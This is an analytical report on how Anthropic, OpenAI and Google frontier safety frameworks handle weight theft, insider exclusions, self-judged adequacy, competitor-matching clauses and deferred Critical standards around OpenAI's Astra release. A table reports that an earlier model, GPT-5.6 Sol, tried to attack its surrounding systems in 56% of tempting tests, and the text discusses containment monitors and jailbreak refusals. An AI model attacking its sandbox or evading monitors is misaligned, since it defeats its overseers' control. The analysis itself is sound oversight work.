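Google relies on its baseline controls to deal with misuse by insiders and, unlike Anthropic, does not distinguish between employees with and without access. Theft by insiders is a separate problem, because an employee can ask an internal model for help with a weapon without ever touching the weights. Google's level 2+ covers such theft, and Google raised three thresholds to that level in April 2026. This moved Google towards covering insiders, a year after Anthropic had moved away from doing so. The new level fits poorly with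 Google's own argument, since the insiders and well-resourced groups it is meant to address are much the same attackers as OC3. Google may have decided that these attackers matter because they could pass the weights on.

OpenAI doesn't say which attackers its security for High models has to stop, and it doesn't exclude any. An auditor can still check the practices in its appendix, because a login without a second proof of identity violates them whoever the attacker is. Testing whether those practices are enough is harder, because a company that hires people to attack its systems has to tell them how much they may spend and whether they may bribe staff. If a team with a budget of $10 million and a bribed engineer gets the weights, OpenAI can say that it never promised to stop such an attack. A failed attempt by a team with $50,000 would be almost no evidence that the practices could stop organised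 crime.

OpenAI requires itself to have comprehensive threat models, which presumably describe particular attackers. An auditor who could read them could test OpenAI's security against those attackers. But the threat models are internal, so OpenAI could change which attackers they cover without telling anyone. Anthropic, by contrast, had to publish its change to footnote 11, which is how critics found out about it.

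### If the thief passes the weights on

Anthropic and Google both compare how much a thief could gain from a model with the thief's ability to steal it. This comparison overlooks a capable thief who has no use for a biological weapon but gives the weights to someone who wants one.

Anthropic's planned tests measure how much a model would help a state or a well-funded gang do harm, so they can't rule out harm from a group that could do little with the model itself but sells the weights or puts them online. A leak would also let large numbers of people use a model without safeguards, which was Anthropic's main worry at the CBRN threshold. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely to lead to the same outcome, but a leak can't be undone.

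The objection is stronger for some attackers than for others. An intelligence agency that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, since a leak would reveal the operation, end its advantage over other states and perhaps arm terrorists against its own country. Someone else might still steal the copy from the agency. A criminal gang would usually steal a model to sell it or extort money, and may publish it if a ransom demand fails. Employees' motives vary the most. Some might want money, and others might believe that everyone should have the model.

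The number of employees also matters more than Anthropic suggested. Suppose each of $n$ employees with access has an independent chance $p$ of stealing and leaking the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 1% a year for the 100 people in the narrow reading of footnote 11 and about 4% for the 400 in the broad reading. These figures are invented, and the true value of $p$ may be far lower. But one leak is enough to give everyone the model, so the fact that these people are "relatively few employees" is not a sufficient reason to ignore them. Anthropic would also need a reason to think that each of them is very unlikely to leak the model.

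One defense of Anthropic is that a leak adds little if people can already download an equally capable model, though this would be a reason to drop the whole standard, not just the part about insiders. Another is that Anthropic did more in practice than it had promised, since its two-party system obstructs the employees whom footnote 11 excluded. Karnofsky pointed out in the discussion that a theft by an excluded attacker would still be a security incident for Anthropic. But if Anthropic had switched off the two-party system, an auditor would have struggled to show a breach of its commitments, because the people the system mainly restrains were out of scope.

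### How an exclusion affects a test

A promise to stop every thief would be useless to an auditor because no company can keep it. Readers already know that, so a report that a company had fallen short wouldn't help them judge whether a criminal gang could steal the weights.

Exclusions let the auditor give a test team definite rules. Under version 2.2, the team could have used known software flaws, sent deceptive emails and bribed a salesperson, but it could not have recruited a researcher with permanent access. If the team had obtained the weights within these rules, Anthropic would have had little basis for calling the test unfair.

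The company gets this clarity by promising less. If it promised to stop only amateurs, an auditor could confirm within a week that it had kept its promise, even if professional thieves had copied the weights. Anthropic's May 2025 revision is a milder example. An auditor can't measure whether an insider is "highly sophisticated", but can check a list of permissions to see who has access. The new test was therefore easier to apply, apart from the overlap, but it left out the people best placed to steal the weights.

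An exclusion makes a promise easier to check only if investigators can tell whether it applies. If they never learn who carried out a theft, a company that has excluded certain states can say that one of them may have been responsible. Anthropic could have prevented this by treating any unidentified thief as in scope. It could also have defined more of its exclusions by method of attack, because investigators can often tell from traces on a server whether an intruder used a previously unknown flaw, even when they can't identify the intruder.

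Excluding insiders also affects the defence against outsiders. A commenter on Habryka's post doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if the exclusion covered a large share of its technical staff, because criminals typically break in by taking over an employee's account. Even if the employee were excluded, the commitment would still cover the criminals. To stop them, Anthropic would have to limit what someone can do from that employee's account, which requires many of the same controls as stopping the employee.

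## Clauses that rest on the developer's own judgment of adequacy

Even when a company has named the attackers it means to stop, someone must judge whether its security would stop them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each leave that judgment to people inside the company, but they differ in who decides, what those people have to write down and whether anyone can overrule them.

### Anthropic: a fact or a finding?

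Version 2.2 left Anthropic to decide whether it had met its old promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing weights, although the promise reads like an outcome standard. Staff would compile a Safeguards Report that documented the security measures and made "an affirmative case" that they were enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would then make "the ultimate determination". Before going ahead with the model, they had to give the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

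Neither the board nor the Trust had a vote at this point. A board can usually dismiss a chief executive, but that is a drastic response to a disagreement over a security report. Anthropic also planned to collect feedback from staff and outside experts, but generally to improve its methods for the next report. The two decision-makers would "likely" ask for feedback before deciding only when the issue was high-stakes.

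The policy supports two readings of what would have broken the promise. Under section 4.3, Anthropic could proceed if "we determine" that it has met the standard, so a signed determination would be enough. Under section 6.1, it could proceed if "we have implemented" the required safeguards, which is a question of fact that the chief executive could get wrong. Habryka's argument about the cloud providers depends on the second reading, which is probably closer to what Anthropic meant. The company described the whole policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models "unless we have implemented" adequate measures. But it named nobody else who could rule that the two decision-makers had been wrong.

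In version 3.4, the same two people base their decision on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and which covers all its public models at once. They now tell the board and the Trust promptly after approving the report, so in most cases the board's position is slightly weaker than before. Its position is stronger if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway, because the board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves.

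Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" about the risk from theft of model weights. An outsider can find fault with an argument more easily than with a conclusion given without reasons, but people may disagree about what makes an argument strong. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and thinks the best solution is for third parties to determine which arguments are adequate. For now, its own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

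Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections is easier to check. Anthropic still judges whether it has kept the promise, but it described many of those protections in May 2025, so an auditor could compare its current protections with that description. If two-party control had disappeared, for example, the auditor could ask what had replaced it.

### OpenAI: safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk

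OpenAI promises not to deploy a High-capability model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, the company claimed to have set "stronger requirements" for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice.

Under its framework, OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what threshold it must reach, and it uses a similar method for security controls. The Safeguards Report must then cover the results, the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. If OpenAI's staff decide that the security team must notice a simulated theft within an hour, and the team takes six hours, the control has failed OpenAI's own test, and an auditor could show this. But OpenAI gives no rule for choosing the thresholds, or for reaching an overall verdict when, for example, ten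 tests pass and two fail.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about version 2, calls the High standard "super vague" and objects that "it's impossible to evaluate security level based on principles like these". The objection is right about the overall level of security, but an auditor can still check the individual practices.

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, more tests or stronger safeguards, and it tries to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Leadership makes the final decision and may accept "any residual risks", though the board can reverse its decision. The group's members serve one-year terms and need Leadership to reappoint them, so a member who delays Leadership's launches by repeatedly finding safeguards insufficient still needs Leadership's approval to stay in the group.

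If the group found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive launched the model anyway, OpenAI could say that Leadership had accepted the remaining risk, as the framework allows. A critic could say that OpenAI had deployed a High model without sufficient safeguards, according to the group it made responsible for assessing them. The critic would have the better case, because the power to make the final decision doesn't improve the safeguards. Someone might find out about the disagreement, because OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations. OpenAI also publishes its reasons for deploying a model, but it may redact or summarise them.

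In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its judgments about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group. This is looser than version 2, under which the group reviews every deployment in scope. The phrase comes from a blog post, so it may just be careless wording. But if the replacement for version 2 also uses "may", the group's review will have become optional.

### Google: the recommended level, or something else

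Google's commitment is the hardest for an auditor to check, because Google can meet it either by applying the recommended level of security or by judging for itself that "the level of security applied is adequate".

The word "or" matters a great deal here. Let $L$ mean that Google has reached the recommended level, $P$ that OpenAI has all the security practices it requires for High models, and $J$ that the company judges its protection sufficient. The two conditions are then

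$$\text{Google: } L \lor J \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } P \land J.$$

An auditor can't establish a breach just by proving that Google hasn't reached the security level it recommends, because Google may still judge its security adequate. For models at the lower Tracked Capability Levels, Google recommends no security level, so its own judgment is the only test. OpenAI requires certain practices, and proof that one is missing establishes a breach, whatever OpenAI thinks of its security.

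Google doesn't specify who makes this judgment. An "appropriate governance function" has to approve external deployments, but it reviews the risk that remains after deployment mitigations, such as monitoring users. Google also requires a safety case for models above a Critical Capability Level, but again as part of assessing deployment mitigations. The framework doesn't require a written argument that the weights are secure enough. Version 3.1 added a governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures", but it doesn't name a body or give anyone a veto. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* fairly calls the section "thin".

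Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that mitigations should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It could therefore reject a security measure that would help if it judged the harm to innovation too great. Google already reasons this way about models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but thinks that automated defences could limit the damage and that the benefits of stronger security probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation.

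| Text | Who decides | Written record | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards Report | Nobody named |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The same two people | Risk Report, with internal feedback | Board and Trust must approve if comparison with other companies plays a major role; otherwise nobody named |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Chief executive or designee, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report, Safeguards Report and the group's reasoning | The board |
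| Google, version 3.1 | Not specified for security | None specified for security | Nobody named |

### Measuring security against other companies

One ground on which Google may find its security adequate is that it matches or exceeds "the level of security applied to other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles". Google doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the best protected of these models, the average or the worst. If another company has published the weights of a similar model, any security at all would exceed that model's. This may be reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing Google's model when anyone can download a similar one. But "other models" could also include Google's own, so an earlier Gemini model that never reached the recommended level could be used as the standard for the next one.

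All three companies have written clauses that take other developers' conduct into account.

| Clause | What other developers do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 3.1, section 1.3.5 | Apply the same or weaker security to similar models | Treat its own security as adequate | None stated |
| Google 3.1, section 2.2 | Apply weaker security to similar, publicly available models | Adjust the recommended level | None stated |
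| OpenAI 2, section 4.2 | Deploy models above a threshold | Count the existing risk when judging whether its own safeguards are sufficient | None stated |
| OpenAI 2, section 4.3 | Release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Adjust the safeguards it requires in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk; a public acknowledgement; safeguards that remain stronger than the other developer's, with information to support this claim |
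| Anthropic 2.2, footnote 17 | Pass a threshold, or come close to it, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI; press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic 3.4, section 3 | Create much of the risk regardless of what Anthropic does | Go ahead despite high risk across the industry | Compare its models and mitigations with competitors'; approval by the board and the Trust |

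OpenAI's section 4.3 is much stricter than Google's clauses, partly because it requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done before changing anything. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' deployments in every assessment under section 4.2, where none of section 4.3's conditions applies. Another company's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary decision without any public acknowledgement. It is also unclear whether section 4.3 covers security, because OpenAI sometimes uses "safeguards" to include security controls and sometimes mentions the two separately.

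Anthropic has also tied one commitment to its competitors' progress. If it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. An auditor could ask when and on what evidence that belief changed.

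Comparisons with other companies make more sense for misuse than for theft. If a competitor sells a dangerous model without safeguards, customers can already get dangerous help there, so a second such product adds less risk. A competitor with poorly guarded weights hasn't given anyone anything yet. Suppose thieves have an independent 10% chance each year of stealing a similar model from each of two developers. The chance of at least one theft is

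$$1-0.9^2=19\%.$$

If two developers each have a 10% risk and only one reduces its risk to 1%, the total falls from about 19% to about 11%. Google argues that its recommended security levels are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them. That argument is stronger when more developers are careless. With five others at 10%, the same improvement reduces the total only from about 47% to 42%.

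### Two developers who cite each other

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Both recommend a high security level for such models, but neither has reached it. Both use Google's test of matching other models.

| Month | Alder | Birch | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Two people must approve copying; patches take 30 days | One person may copy alone; patches take 2 days | None |
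| March | One person may copy alone; patches take 30 days | No change | Alder cites Birch's rule on copying |
| June | No change | One person may copy alone; patches take 30 days | Birch cites Alder's patching times |

Alder and Birch each described the other accurately, but because they compared one control at a time, both ended up with the weaker version of each control. Google's phrase "level of security" suggests comparing security as a whole. On that basis, Alder should have failed in March, when it was no better than Birch on copying and worse on patching. But comparing overall security wouldn't make either company improve. If the two are equal, each matches the other however low their security is, and neither has to reach the level it recommends.

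OpenAI's conditions in section 4.3 would prevent most of this, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other. If both measure correctly, only the company with stronger safeguards can reduce them, and they must remain stronger than the other company's.

The difficulty is that developers know little about each other's security. Suppose security had a score, and each company underestimated the other's by $e$ points but kept its own $m$ points above that estimate. If the other company's true score is $s$, a company that adjusts its security ends up at

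$$s-e+m.$$

Suppose Alder and Birch both start with a security score of 80. Each underestimates the other's score by an error of 10 points and keeps its own score a margin of 2 points above that estimate. Alder cuts its security to 72, Birch responds by cutting to 64, and Alder then cuts to 56. The scores keep falling as long as the error is larger than the margin, and each cut might look too small to increase the overall risk "meaningfully". Birch could stop the decline at the start by showing that its real score was 80, but it would have to reveal something about its security. A promise like OpenAI's to publicly acknowledge any adjustment would help because it would at least alert Birch to the mistake.

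### The case that these clauses can't be broken

The worry about adequacy judgments can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. A developer satisfies the clause by judging its own security adequate.
2. The clause contains no other measure of adequacy, so no fact about the security can contradict the judgment.
3. Nobody outside the company can overturn the judgment.
4. A developer that goes ahead with a model must have judged its security adequate, because otherwise it would have stopped.
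5. Outsiders can't see the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment.

If the first four premises are true, a developer can't break the clause by going ahead with a model. If the fifth is true, outsiders couldn't discover a breach even if one were possible. A theft of the weights would be only weak evidence of a breach, as it would be for a promise to protect weights "appropriately".

Changing threats give developers a good reason to set the standard late, but don't justify having no written standard. Google, for example, says it may choose specific mitigations only when a model reaches a threshold, "informed by the threat landscape at that time". A company could choose its measures when the model is nearly ready and still write them down before testing begins. OpenAI's thresholds for individual safeguards come close to this.

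Another objection to fixed lists, that they encourage box-ticking, is a reason to supplement them with judgment, as OpenAI does for High models, but not to replace them. Anthropic stopped using prespecified capability tests in October 2024 partly because such tests "may miss emerging risks". A list of security measures has the same weakness, as the defence of Google's use of RAND's goals showed.

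The reply that does most damage to the argument is that an auditor can examine a written case for honesty and sound reasoning. Suppose a company's report says that a second person approves every copy of the weights and that hired attackers failed to reach them. An auditor might find that:

- the chief executive signed the report a week after the launch
- the storage records show 40 copies without approval
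- the attackers did reach the weights once, but the report left this out
- the chief executive had written to a colleague that the security was not good enough
- the attackers never tried to recruit an employee, although the report concludes that insiders pose little risk

The late signature means nobody had made the required judgment when the company launched the model. The letter suggests that the chief executive didn't believe the judgment. Either would refute premise 4, because a company can go ahead without honestly finding that its security is adequate. The unapproved copies and the omitted attack show that the report was false, which would at least break any promise to document the measures accurately. The conclusion about insiders is badly reasoned, but that would be a breach only if the company had promised a sound argument rather than just its own opinion.

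Premise 1 holds because it only describes what an adequacy judgment is. Premise 2 holds for Google's alternative test but not for OpenAI's High models, where a missing practice is a breach. It is doubtful for Anthropic's version 2.2, because a theft by an ordinary criminal gang would have been strong evidence that Anthropic was not "highly protected". Premise 3 also holds. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, but it is part of the company. Anthropic's Trust has a vote only when comparison with other developers plays a major role, and Anthropic's outside reviewers can publish their disagreement but can't block a decision. Premise 5 is mostly true of the public, but it needn't be true of an auditor or of the 200 or more employees with whom Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports.

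A developer can break an adequacy clause by lying or by skipping the judgment, but generally not by making an honest mistake. This is a serious gap, because overconfidence is probably a more common cause of poor security than fraud. The gap is widest for Google, whose framework doesn't require a written case for security that an auditor could examine.

A company could make these clauses much easier to check by stating in advance what evidence would change its judgment. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic made a similar commitment for misuse, requiring itself to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show a deployed system was operating within the accepted range of risk. Its standard for protecting weights had no such requirement. Anthropic could have promised, for example, to treat its security as inadequate if a hired team reached the weights without help from anyone who already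 had access. The chief executive would still have decided whether security was adequate, but an auditor could have used the team's report to show that the decision was wrong.

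## Capability levels whose security standard was not yet written

A *deferred standard* is a security requirement that a framework attaches to a higher capability level but leaves to be written later. Deferring it has little effect until a model reaches that level. The company must then write the standard while the model is on hold, and the people writing it will know exactly what the company's existing defences can do. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is the clearest test so far of how this works in practice.

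### What OpenAI promised for Critical models

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed the security practices required for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI instead promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard.

This is a better promise than leaving a blank, because the developer is worse off if the standard is late. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but its firm duty was only to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. A review that changed nothing would have met that duty.

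The promise to halt also leaves several points open:

- OpenAI doesn't define "further development", so it is unclear whether safety training or small experiments count.
- The halt starts when a model reaches the Critical level, and OpenAI decides when that has happened.
- The halt ends when OpenAI has *specified* a standard. A separate clause requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.
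- OpenAI doesn't say where the standard has to appear, so an internal document might be enough.

Under the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI would develop a model further only if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower. Good enough safeguards could therefore keep a dangerous model in development, and security only had to be "appropriately tailored" to prevent exfiltration. Under version 2, OpenAI also needed a standard for judging the safeguards.

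### From the first warning to the release

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI names its own infrastructure among the possible targets. These abilities make a model more valuable to a thief, and they make a thief who already has a similar model harder to keep out.

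OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave the first public warning on 7 August. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, but let the rest continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, which is weaker than the framework's "halt".

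OpenAI also paused other work, but mostly for a different reason. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. *Path to Astra* explains that this pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and gave OpenAI time to harden its training systems. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, but smaller-scale training continued.

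OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the warning, and began releasing it on 3 September.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

The answer depends on what was supposed to end the halt.

| What ends the halt | Was it in place by 1 September? | Did OpenAI break the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| A Critical security standard in the published framework | No | Yes, because it went on to release Astra without one |
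| A written standard inside the company | Possibly | No, if the standard covered theft of the weights |
| A decision by OpenAI that its safeguards were sufficient | Yes | No |

The last reading is hard to defend because OpenAI required sufficient safeguards in one clause and a specified standard in another. If a decision about the safeguards were enough, the clause about the standard would add nothing.

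OpenAI's best defence is its internal standard. By 18 August, it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for its research systems, and it applied the strictest of them to Astra. But the examples it gave were isolating model-written code, cutting systems off from the internet and testing those barriers. These measures are for containing a model, and OpenAI didn't say whether its requirements also covered a hacker or employee trying to copy the weights.

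A reader of the framework in 2025 would probably have expected a published standard, since OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework first. But the promise doesn't mention publication, so an outsider can't prove a breach. An auditor could learn much more by asking OpenAI for the Critical security standard as it stood on 1 September. If OpenAI couldn't produce one, it would have broken its promise on any reasonable reading.

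OpenAI tightened controls first, and designated Astra as Critical only after it had put the main safeguards in place. If it had treated Astra as Critical on 7 August as a precaution, as it had treated ChatGPT agent as High, the halt would have begun that day.

### Measures for theft, containment and misuse

OpenAI built its safeguards for Astra around two dangers: someone using the model for a cyberattack, and the model taking harmful actions without permission. OpenAI did not treat theft of the weights as a separate danger, although a thief would be free to use Astra for attacks.

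OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, listed "checkpoint encryption" alongside isolation and monitoring. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave slightly more detail in two short paragraphs on security controls. The table groups the measures by the main problem each addresses.

| Aim | Measures OpenAI described | Test results published |
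|---|---|---|
| Stop theft of the weights | Encrypted checkpoints, tighter access controls, restrictions on outbound data, detection of attempts to copy weights, an insider-risk programme | None alongside its description of these controls |
| Contain the model's own actions | Sandboxes, isolated networks, monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions, tests of its behaviour before internal use | Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in a test that tempted it to; GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests |
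| Stop misuse by users | Training to refuse requests, classifiers, stricter limits on risky accounts, vetted access to advanced features | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The figures on refusals and on Astra's own behaviour provide almost no evidence about theft. An administrator can copy a decrypted checkpoint without prompting Astra, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning has nothing to detect. The thief can then train the refusals away.

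Some containment measures help against theft. Isolated networks make it harder for anyone to send the weights out, and by 18 August OpenAI was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold all the time. Both would also help if the model tried to copy itself. But an employee with permission to move checkpoints might get past barriers built to confine a model.

The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers misuse in biology and cybersecurity relatively low-stakes for models that customers can reach only through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw a model if people clearly misuse it, and small-scale misuse will probably come before anything worse. This is reassuring only if the weights stay with the developer.

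It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI added for Astra. OpenAI already required data encryption for High models, so checkpoint encryption might strengthen that control or fill a gap in it. The restrictions on outbound data, the detection of weight theft and the insider-risk programme are more clearly additions to the High requirements. OpenAI also now mentions "model weights" by name.

But OpenAI described these controls only as they stood at release. It did not say which attackers they should stop or how well they must work, and it could drop any of them for its next Critical model without changing the framework. The system card summarises an internal Safeguards Report and omits details that might help attackers. A reader of the summary can't test the claim that the weights are well protected, though an auditor might find the missing evidence in the full report.

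### Has OpenAI written the standard since?

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention a written Critical security standard, and neither does the security section of the system card. If OpenAI had such a standard before the release, it evidently kept it internal.

The missing standard is probably not in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, although that document has a section on security. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. In its August and September announcements about Astra, OpenAI also judged the model only against the Preparedness Framework.

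OpenAI promised on 18 August to develop that framework further. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) asked whether the new version would turn the emergency safeguards into permanent requirements. By mid-November there was no clear sign that it had. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", referring to practices for documenting the safety of training runs.

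On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to release. It also said it believed frontier training should take place without live internet access. A requirement to that effect would make theft over the network harder, and an auditor could test compliance. But OpenAI stated this as a belief about the responsible approach given the current state of research, so it could change its position without breaking a commitment.

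Outside assessors may not fill the gap. OpenAI let in four organisations in November, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes work on how models behave and whether monitoring would catch misbehaviour. None of the four has the stated task of testing security by trying to steal the weights.

### Anthropic's security above ASL-3

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic also named an ASL-4 Security Standard but wrote almost none of it. It said that the standard would protect weights against state-level attackers, and that AI able to speed up research dramatically might need a stricter one. It planned to explain the requirements for the higher CBRN threshold in a later update.

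That was more than OpenAI wrote about Critical models, because it identified a type of attacker. But "state-level" could have meant either RAND's SL4 or its SL5, and RAND considered SL5 out of reach at the time.

Anthropic never finished the ASL-4 standard. In version 3, it split the subject among its own plans, its recommendations for the industry and the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.

| Where Anthropic put it | Security it describes | What would show a failure |
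|---|---|---|
| Its own plans | ASL-3 protections maintained or improved; logs of all critical AI development work, searched with the help of AI | A protection that disappeared without a replacement, or work missing from the logs |
| Recommendations for the whole industry | Roughly SL4 for models that help create novel weapons or greatly speed up research | Security below SL4, though this alone would not break a promise by Anthropic |
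| Frontier Safety Roadmap | At first, research projects on ambitious new security methods; later, more detailed goals | A missed goal, which would not break a binding commitment |

Under the new arrangement, readers learn more about the security that Anthropic thinks a powerful model needs. But the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own are weaker than those it recommends, and the Roadmap doesn't oblige it to close the gap. A completed Roadmap goal can also prove little about security. For example, Anthropic reported within about two months that it had met an early goal of launching research projects, but such projects can start on time without producing anything that prevents theft.

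This gap became more pressing in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that the company as a whole had met its AI R&D threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 alone had not met the threshold, so it could still argue that its recommendation of roughly SL4 did not yet apply.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to address such gaps. If Anthropic claims in its next report that it has met the AI research threshold, readers can check whether the report also compares the company's security with SL4. The comparison would show what Anthropic believes about its security, but only someone with access to its systems could check whether that belief is correct.

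### Google's condition on level 4

Google has so far written only part of its security standard for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends level 4, which has a goal taken from RAND but no required measures.

Google writes that the field as a whole "must" adopt this level, which places the duty on a group. Google can't make its rivals improve their security, and a rival that ignores Google's framework breaks no promise. Google also doesn't say which developers make up the field, so an auditor wouldn't know whether one careless developer in another country would be enough to leave the condition unmet.

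Google's adoption of level 4 might in practice depend on what others do, although Google doesn't formally make it conditional. This is because Google has a clause on matching other companies' security and argues that strong security at a single company does little for society.

This argument is weakest for the first company to reach the threshold. If only Google has such a model, thieves can't steal the capability from anyone else, so Google's security determines whether it spreads. Waiting for the rest of the field would then leave the model less protected when security matters most. Google could address this by promising level 4 for any model that is clearly ahead of its rivals, and applying the condition only once they catch up. Anthropic already has a similar commitment to delay development under some conditions while it has a significant lead.

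### How much can a company write in advance?

There is a good case for deferring at least part of a standard. Even RAND's experts disagreed about the measures for its two highest levels. Companies can also easily overlook something, as OpenAI did. Before the Hugging Face break-in, it concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and didn't monitor every run that used tools. A standard written in 2025 might well have had the same gap.

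These are reasons to put off choosing the methods, but a company can set the goal much earlier. RAND had defined its groups of attackers by 2024. In 2025, OpenAI could have promised to stop developing a Critical model unless an outside team with defined resources had tried and failed to steal its weights, while leaving its engineers free to choose the defences. A successful attack would have shown that the company had to stop.

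*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said in 2025 that the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high". OpenAI declared that Astra had reached it less than 17 months after publishing version 2, sooner than the word "later" might suggest.

A late start limits what a standard can require. Suppose a new control takes $b$ days to build and the company has $n$ days between the warning and the planned release. If $b$ is larger than $n$, the company must delay the model by

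$$b-n$$

days or release it without the control. Astra's release came 27 days after the warning. Changing who may open a checkpoint might take a week, but replacing the hardware in a data centre could easily take six months. A company that started such a replacement only after the warning would have to hold the model for about five more months. Anyone writing the standard in August would have had a strong reason to leave the hardware out, however useful it was.

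OpenAI has sometimes slowed down despite pressure to release models. Its pauses caused what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and it later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are evidence that OpenAI takes the risks seriously, but it made them at its own discretion. An outsider couldn't have used the framework to show that OpenAI was holding a model back for too short a time.

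A minimum period between publishing a standard and relying on it would reduce the pressure. If OpenAI had promised to publish its Critical security standard at least 30 days before releasing a model that needed it, and had published it on the day it designated Astra, it could have released the model no earlier than 1 October, four weeks later than it did. Critics would have had those four weeks to point out that the safeguards included little about theft, and anyone could have compared the publication and release dates to check whether OpenAI had waited.

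## How revisions change what can be checked

An auditor who visits a company once a year compares its practice with the policy in force that day. Suppose the company used to promise that two people would approve every copy of the weights, but now promises only to "restrict access". An auditor who finds someone copying weights alone would record no failure. As Zhu points out, an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unnoticed change as the new baseline.

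Anyone can compare two versions of a framework line by line, but most readers rely on the company's account of the changes. That account may be an announcement, a changelog, or a *redline*, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked.

Zhu's September 2026 study measures how much readers can learn from these accounts. It covers the 12 developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Seven of them have published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 of their revisions, counting each commitment once per revision.

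### The silent revision rate

A change is *material* if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, how much the company discloses, or what happens after a given result. For each material change, Zhu asks what someone would learn from the company's account alone. Suppose a company cuts its outside security audits from one a year to one every two years. The change is:

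- *announced* if the company says that audits will be less frequent
- *partially announced* if it says only that it has updated its audit provisions
- *silent* if it publishes an account that doesn't mention audits

The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that readers can't identify from the account. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't. If there are $M$ material changes, of which $S$ are silent and $P$ are partially announced, the rates are

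$$\text{strict}=\frac{S+P}{M},\qquad \text{lenient}=\frac{S}{M}.$$

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. So 67% of the changes were not fully announced, including the 31% that were not announced at all.

The figures for the whole study are similar. Zhu found 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with an account, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. The rates exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, because xAI published no account of them.

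The rates depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company loosens three commitments in one section and mentions only one, the other two changes are silent, but a reader at least knows which section to look at. When Zhu counted by section, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

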